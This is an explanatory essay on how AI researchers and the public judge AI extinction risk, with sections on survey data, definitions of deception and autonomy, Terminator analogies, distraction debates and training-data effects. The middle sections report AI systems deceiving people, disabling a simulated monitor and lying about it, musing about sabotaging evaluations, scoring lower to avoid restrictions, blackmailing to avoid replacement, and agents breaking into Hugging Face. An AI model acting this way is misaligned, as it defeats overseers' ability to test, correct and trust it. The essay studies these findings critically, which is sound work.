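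One question was how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In 2023, the median answer was 5% and the average 16.2%. In 2024, according to Portfolio, the median was 10% and the average 18.3%. The median doubled while the average rose by only about two percentage points, which can happen when people choose round numbers. If slightly fewer than half of respondents answer 10% or more, the median may be 5%, and a few more answers of 10% or higher can move it straight to 10%.

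Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes headlines reporting that researchers in the 2023 survey saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. Such headlines leave out disempowerment and hide the disagreement among researchers. In the 2024 round, 51% of researchers gave a probability of at least 10% across three versions of the question, and 26% gave at least 25%.

In 2023, the share of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance of AI causing extinction ranged from 38% to 51%, depending on the wording of the question. The highest figures came from a version that asked about people being unable to control advanced AI. This is odd, because losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so its probability can't be higher than the total. Mentioning a specific cause probably makes a disaster easier to imagine.

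A brief search found no representative poll that put this question to the public. Pollsters usually ask whether extinction is "likely" or a "high risk" instead of asking for a percentage, and someone who gives it a 10% chance could call it unlikely but a high risk. Among researchers, 26% put the chance of disaster at 25% or more, so at most 26% can have thought it more likely than not. In the poll for *The Argument*, 27% of voters said AI was likely to cause human extinction. Voters were therefore at least as likely as researchers to expect disaster, even though the researchers' question also covered disempowerment and set no deadline. The comparison is rough, because some voters may call a one-in-three chance "likely".

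*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) used an adapted version of the AI Impacts question with the audience of an event at Harvard University. Before the event, the audience's average answer was 50.5%, three times the researchers' average in 2023. People who attend an event about AI existential risk are hardly typical of the public. They also answered more than two years after the researchers did, and chose from ranges instead of writing a number.

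Researchers worry more about other things. In the 2024 round, respondents judged how concerned people should be about various developments over the next 30 years.

| Development | Researchers who saw cause for substantial or extreme concern |
|---|---|
| AI makes it easier to spread false information, such as deepfakes | 83% |
| Large-scale manipulation of public opinion | 77% |
| Dangerous groups get powerful tools, authoritarian rulers control their populations, or inequality grows | 69–72% |
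| A powerful AI has badly set goals | 46% |

The first two are about deceiving people, but not necessarily about AI that deceives for its own ends. Without matching questions about this kind of strategic deception, we can't tell whether researchers or the public expect it more.

On autonomy, researchers resemble the American public, since both worry more about people misusing AI than about AI acting on its own.

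People can also be hopeful and worried at once. In 2023, 68% of researchers thought that machines surpassing people at every task were more likely to lead to good outcomes than bad ones, yet almost half of these optimists put the chance of extremely bad outcomes at 5% or more. Portfolio mentions a different study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named the risk to humanity's existence as their main concern. These findings are compatible, because someone who gives extinction a 10% chance could still spend more time worrying about biased hiring software.

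### Who counts as a researcher

All these percentages depend on who was invited and who replied. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, which left 1,580 respondents after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake. In the survey on subjective experience, 6.2% of the researchers who received an invitation took part.

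A low response rate distorts results most when people's opinions affect whether they reply. Dreksler's team reduced this risk by saying in the invitation only that the survey was about AI, so researchers fascinated by machine consciousness had no special reason to answer. They also offered a $50 voucher, which should attract some people who don't care about the topic. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the leader of its surveys argues that people underestimate how robust the method is because they misunderstand it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) still lists selection as a weakness of such surveys, because they may include too many people who are optimistic about what AI can achieve.

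The surveys also probably underrepresent the people who build the most advanced systems, because leading AI companies publish less than they used to at the venues from which AI Impacts drew its list. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers from companies and universities in August and September 2025. Twenty called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks, but the academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that it would lead to explosive growth. A survey of mostly academics may therefore understate the alarm inside the companies.

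Individual warnings from those companies are hard to compare with a survey. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%. The summary at the top of the article changes this to "this decade", which would leave a little over three years. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports on interviews that the non-profit Palisade Research published with 12 current and former employees of AI companies. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called that absurdly high, while Geoffrey Irving, who used to work there, put it at about 50%.

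Nanda's minimum equals the median in the AI Impacts survey, so his figure is less unusual than it sounds. The interviews can't show what his colleagues think, because Palisade found people through its own contacts and included a disproportionate number from safety teams.

Researchers' answers also go out of date quickly. AI Impacts asks researchers when there will be a 50% chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their answer was 2059 in the 2022 survey, 2047 a year later and 2042 in December 2024. Asked instead when machines could take over every occupation, they said 2098, so the wording of the question changed the answer more than two years of progress did.

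Dreksler's team, Pew and AI Impacts all finished their surveys before 2025, well before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports on a newer survey, in which the news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in October 2026. About 30% thought it very plausible that an AI able to improve itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33% thought it somewhat plausible. Even so, 48.5% expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run.

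In October 2026, almost 40% of these researchers wanted companies to slow the development of the most advanced systems. In December 2024, 34% of AI Impacts' respondents said slower progress would make them most optimistic about the next five years, and another 34% preferred faster progress. The higher figure in 2026 may not reflect a change of opinion, since the questions differed and a result from 103 people could easily be off by nine points.

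## What researchers fear and what the public imagines

Two people who tell a pollster that AI might deceive us or slip out of control may mean different things. One may picture a machine that becomes conscious, resents its makers and plots against them, while the other pictures a program doing what its training rewarded, with results nobody wanted. Researchers usually define deception and autonomy by what a system does, so a program can meet both definitions without feeling anything or wishing anyone harm.

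### Deception without malice

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines deception as behaviour that "systematically produces false beliefs in others". Governments initiated this review of the evidence at a 2023 summit, and more than 100 experts contributed to it. According to a note, the definition covers only a system's observable behaviour and makes no assumption about whether the system is conscious.

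Most of the ChatGPT users whom Zhan, Xu and colleagues interviewed thought the chatbot couldn't deceive anyone intentionally without being conscious. Even if they are right, ChatGPT would still be deceptive in the researchers' sense if it regularly left people with false beliefs about what it had done.

*AI Deception*, a 2023 survey of examples (not the later paper by Chen, Fang and colleagues with the same short title), used a slightly narrower definition, which required the false beliefs to help bring about some outcome other than the truth, such as winning a game or pleasing a user. Its examples include Pluribus, a poker program that made a large bet with a weak hand and scared the other players into folding. A program that learns to win at poker will learn to bluff because bluffing wins money, even if it has no dislike of its opponents.

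Cicero, the Diplomacy program that people credited with hardly any feeling, went further. Playing as France, it agreed with Germany to attack England through the North Sea, then promised to protect England there. Once England believed the promise, Cicero told Germany it was ready to attack. Meta had tried to make Cicero honest, partly by training it on truthful messages, but it had also built Cicero to win.

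Developers can also reward deception by accident, because people who rate a chatbot's replies can reward only what looks correct to them. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which such feedback made AI systems better at convincing people their answers were right, but no more accurate.

In other tests, researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", and some models disabled a simulated monitoring system and then made false statements about what they had done. The instruction strongly encouraged this behavior, so the tests don't measure how often a model would do the same for an ordinary customer. But they do show that a model can mislead people in pursuit of a goal that someone else gave it.

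Researchers are especially worried about models deceiving their testers. In a 2025 evaluation, OpenAI's model o3 was told before answering questions about dangerous subjects that a high score might lead developers to remove its abilities. It guessed that this was a test and wrote, "Should we purposely sabotage ourselves to get deployed?" One such sentence doesn't establish that the model had a plan. But Bengio and colleagues also describe experiments in which models did score lower after being told that high scores would restrict their use. If models can reliably lower their scores in this way, a company could release a dangerous model because it passed its tests.

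An AI's bad behaviour can come from ordinary gaps in its training. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) examines why Claude 4 blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being replaced. It attributes the behaviour mainly to safety training that consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, whereas the blackmail test had the model act as an agent with tools. Adding tools to the safety exercises substantially reduced the bad behaviour, even though the exercises didn't require them. Training on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations cut the rate of bad behaviour across three tests only from 22% to 15%, but examples in which the assistant also explained its values cut it to about 3%. Although this is a company's account of its own product, such large changes are easier to explain by the model's training than by a fixed will to survive.

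Defining deception by behaviour lets researchers study it without first settling whether machines have minds. But most readers don't know this definition, so a person who sees the headline "AI deceives its testers" will probably imagine a motive, as Ben did with the refund confirmation.

### Autonomy as the length of a task

Researchers often measure autonomy by the longest task that an AI agent can complete unaided. They time skilled people on a set of tasks, give the same tasks to the agent, and work out how long a task can get before the agent fails too often. A task's length is the time a skilled person takes, so an agent may finish a "half-hour" task in a few minutes.

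According to Bengio and colleagues, agents in 2025 could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. The length of task they could complete had doubled every seven months on average since 2019. Newer agents can manage longer tasks.

An agent that scores well on this measure may be perfectly obedient. Researchers worry because a longer task lets an agent take more steps before anyone checks its work, and because the agent may have learned a slightly different goal from the one its developers intended.

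In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game, always putting the coin in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. It had learned to reach that location, which earned the same reward during training as collecting the coin. The agent was good at getting there, and its failure involved no malice. A more capable agent with a similarly wrong goal could do real damage, and making it better at long tasks wouldn't correct the goal.

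Bengio and colleagues say an AI would need three things for people to lose control of it in the way that worries researchers most: the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and access to something important, such as a power grid or the computers it runs on. A customer service chatbot that can only send messages would not meet the last condition, however badly it behaved.

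In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that no existing system was capable of causing a permanent loss of control, and noted that researchers had seen the relevant behaviour mostly in laboratories. Five months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI stopped them, so the loss of control was not permanent, but the incident is harder to dismiss than a simulation.

People could lose control of AI without any machine resisting them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) counts as loss of control cases where people deliberately release a highly independent system, and cases where AI gradually gains economic, cultural and political influence. Companies and governments might hand one decision after another to AI, each for a sensible reason, until nobody could easily take them back.

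The belief that AI has feelings could itself contribute to a loss of control. Bengio and colleagues point out that people are forming stronger emotional attachments to AI systems, and that some may try to remove the systems' restrictions for ethical reasons. An AI could then escape human control because people thought it was suffering, whether or not it felt anything.

### The dispute over the Terminator

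Journalists often compare these concerns to *The Terminator*, which annoys many of the people who hold them. The blogger skluug, who claims no expertise in AI, collected several of their complaints. The journalist Kelsey Piper said that stories in which robots "develop a deep loathing for humanity" had damaged work on AI risk by making the idea seem ridiculous. The writer Sam Harris called armies of malicious robots a cartoon fear. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned about advanced AI, complained about journalists who put a picture of the Terminator on every article, and said that nobody sensible expects computers to turn malicious spontaneously.

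skluug replies that Skynet doesn't hate anyone. In the first film, it sees all people as a threat, and in *Terminator 2* it fights back when its operators panic and try to switch it off. This is close to what researchers call instrumental convergence, the idea that many different goals would give a system the same reasons to stay switched on and gather resources. An agent with instructions to book a train can't book it after someone has shut it down. For skluug, the film therefore conveys the essential worry, that people may build something more powerful than themselves that doesn't share their goals.

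skluug is right about the plot, but hatred is only part of the objection. *Terminator 2* gives the exact minute at which Skynet becomes self-aware, and the war follows from that. A viewer who thinks that machines can never be conscious could reasonably conclude that they can never be dangerous in this way either. On the researchers' definitions, this doesn't follow, because a system can deceive its testers or resist a shutdown without being aware of anything.

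The robot bodies can mislead people too. Skynet is software, but viewers mostly see its metal soldiers. OpenAI's agents needed only an internet connection to attack a company. Slow Boring's *The case for Terminator analogies* defends the comparison but concedes that most people remember the films for Arnold Schwarzenegger as a time-travelling android who gets into fights.

The films also portray a sudden war, whereas some researchers expect a slower loss of control. The journalist Dylan Matthews argued that an AI disaster would be "creepier" than *The Terminator*, drawing on scenarios by the researcher Paul Christiano in which AI systems accumulate influence. skluug points out that Matthews took "influence" to mean persuading people, while Christiano had also meant control of the military. So at least one of the scenarios was more like the film than Matthews suggested.

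skluug accepts that the film's war is too evenly matched if future machines are much cleverer than people, but thinks the honest description would then be "worse than Terminator". An expert who says the danger is nothing like the film, and then describes machines wiping out humanity, may also leave an audience wondering what the expert is hiding.

*against most ai risk analogies* makes a more general criticism that applies to both sides. It argues that people keep mistaking comparisons for arguments, and that a comparison can suggest a detailed, credible account of AI where none exists. Its examples come from people who take the risk seriously, such as the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who compared building advanced AI to inviting a superior alien species to be our slaves. Someone who recognises the plot of *The Terminator* knows what researchers fear, but not why they think it could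 happen.

Much of the dispute is about how audiences react, and neither side offers much evidence. skluug cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who said that two asteroid films in the 1990s coincided with political support for tracking asteroids. But people had also just seen a comet hit Jupiter on the news. Bingaman and colleagues showed people pictures of menacing machines but measured their support for AI, not their understanding of the danger. Researchers could settle this by explaining the risk to two groups, one with the comparison and one without, then asking both groups whether an AI must be conscious or angry to be dangerous.

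### Researchers who think the danger is exaggerated

Some experts think that the public and their own colleagues both exaggerate the danger. According to Bengio and colleagues, those who find a catastrophe implausible argue either that AI will never develop the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Monitoring can do that only if companies use the tools they have, which OpenAI failed to do before the Hugging Face attack.

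Other critics object to how researchers and companies talk about AI. In a 2023 article for *Scientific American*, the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender dismissed talk of the end of humanity as "hype" and called for more attention to the harm AI already does. This fits Bender's view that readers supply the meaning in a chatbot's text. If readers are also imagining a mind behind the text, they may be imagining the chatbot's ambitions too.

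*Expert views about missing AI narratives* (Chubb, Reed and Cowling, 2022) reports similar impatience among 25 scholars from computing, literature, education and other fields, interviewed in the summer of 2020. The scholars described the dominant stories as polarised between AI that solves every problem and AI that threatens people's livelihoods or takes over. All of them found this unhelpful, and they mostly blamed the media, science fiction writers and technology companies. They wanted more stories about everyday uses, such as heating a house or caring for the elderly.

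These interviews can't establish that the stories mislead the public, because the researchers asked experts what they thought the public heard. The researchers also assumed in their questions that there were dominant stories to criticise. Yudkowsky wants people to take extinction seriously without imagining angry robots, whereas several of the scholars thought that talk of superintelligence itself draws attention away from what AI can do now.

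### Whether talk of extinction distracts people

The editors of *Nature* made the same complaint in a 2023 editorial, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, that told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". If they were right, people who read about human extinction from AI should become less concerned about present harms such as biased software, misinformation and job losses.

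*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested whether reading about AI as a threat to humanity distracts people from its present harms. The 10,800 participants were recruited on Prolific between February and June 2024. The first experiment had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Participants were randomly assigned to read five headlines with short introductions on one topic, which was AI's threat to humanity, its present harms, or its benefits, or to a control group that read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' headlines would differ in topic but not in style.

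Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how significant they would be. The headlines about extinction did alarm people. On a five-point scale, they raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Their effects on ratings of present harms were less consistent:

| What people rated about present harms | Experiment and scale | Effect of the extinction headlines | Adjusted P value |
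|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capacity to cause them | First, 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| AI's capacity to cause them | Third, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capacity to cause them | Third, 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| How likely they are | Second, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| How likely they are | Third, 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| How significant they would be | Second, 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| How significant they would be | Third, 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

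A P value measures how easily chance alone could produce a result at least as large as the one observed, and researchers usually call anything below 0.05 significant. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, three or four would probably come out significant even if no headline had any effect, so they adjusted the P values upwards.

Six of the seven estimates are in the opposite direction to what the critics predicted. The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment, which just misses statistical significance. People who have just read about extinction may well find biased hiring software less important by comparison, but the fall did not recur in the larger third experiment. That result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so if the headlines do make present harms seem less important, the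 effect is probably small.

People in all the groups of the third experiment also thought AI was more able and more likely to cause present harms than catastrophes. Talk of extinction would have to overcome that difference before it could displace worries about present harms.

The experiments have limits. Participants read five headlines once and answered straight away, whereas critics are worried about years of coverage. Participants could also rate every danger as serious, but a parliamentary committee can hold only so many hearings, and a charity can't spend the same money on both preventing extinction and investigating biased software. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reviews the dispute and accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's results count against distraction in individuals, but says they leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulation.

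Critics sometimes argue that warnings of extinction increase hype and investment, which then draw attention from present harms. This argument about institutions also needs evidence of cause. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) suggests a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT brought in the investment and the faster development then made more people worry about extinction. It adds that investment wouldn't necessarily distract anyone from present harms, since companies have brands to protect.

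Campaigners may find that the threat of extinction doesn't hold people's attention for long. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings about extinction have not led to sustained public action, and that concern rises more when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. They tested messages on 1,063 people. Two of the four researchers work for a foundation that wants to mobilise the public, so they were looking for the risks that stir people up rather than the most likely ones.

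### Stories that researchers and machines learn from

Researchers who complain about science fiction often know it well. *What AI researchers read* reports a pilot study of 20 AI researchers in the UK, and Dillon (2022), in *Tell me what you read (or watch) and I will tell you*, describes what she and Jennifer Schaffer-Goddard learned from the interviews. One researcher said they wanted to work on robots because of Isaac Asimov's robot stories, and another said William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* had made a team think about a cooler interface. A major British AI research centre has named two communal areas after Asimov and Iain M. Banks, whose novels describe a society run largely by benevolent machines.

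The researchers also used fiction to think about ethics and possible futures. Many said they had to know stories like *The Terminator* to talk to the public, sometimes only to explain why their own work was nothing like them. So researchers and the public share many of the same stories, but researchers have more to compare them with. Twenty interviews about leisure reading can't show whether fiction made anyone more afraid of losing control of AI, and some people may have read Asimov because they already liked robots.

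The fear is older than the films people usually blame for it. Bengio and colleagues trace it to the computing pioneers Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good, who all raised it before HAL or Skynet appeared on screen. They could still have known older stories, such as *Frankenstein* and *R.U.R.* Good later advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001: A Space Odyssey*, so some of the influence ran from research to fiction.

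Fiction might also affect AI itself, because developers train language models on text that includes stories about hostile AI. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained fairly small models from scratch on different collections of text, then had them choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of imaginary situations. A model trained on ordinary web text chose the bad action 45% of the time, compared with 31% for a model trained on text with most discussion of AI removed. Adding invented documents about badly behaved AI raised the rate to 51%, while adding documents about well-behaved AI cut it to 9%. However, the bad examples made no difference in situations that the added documents weren't written to cover, and after further training the model that had learned from them behaved better than the ordinary one. The documents also included imitation news and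 research, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of fiction. Kutasov and colleagues think Claude "most likely" learned what to expect of AI from science fiction, and they cut its blackmail rate from 65% to 19% with documents about its intended character and stories about admirable AIs. The Next Web's headline, *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026), is more definite than this evidence supports, since good stories could improve a model's behaviour even if bad ones hadn't caused the problem. In Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, DeepMind researcher Alexander Turner calls the idea that models learn to misbehave from descriptions of misbehaving AI "pretty hypothetical".
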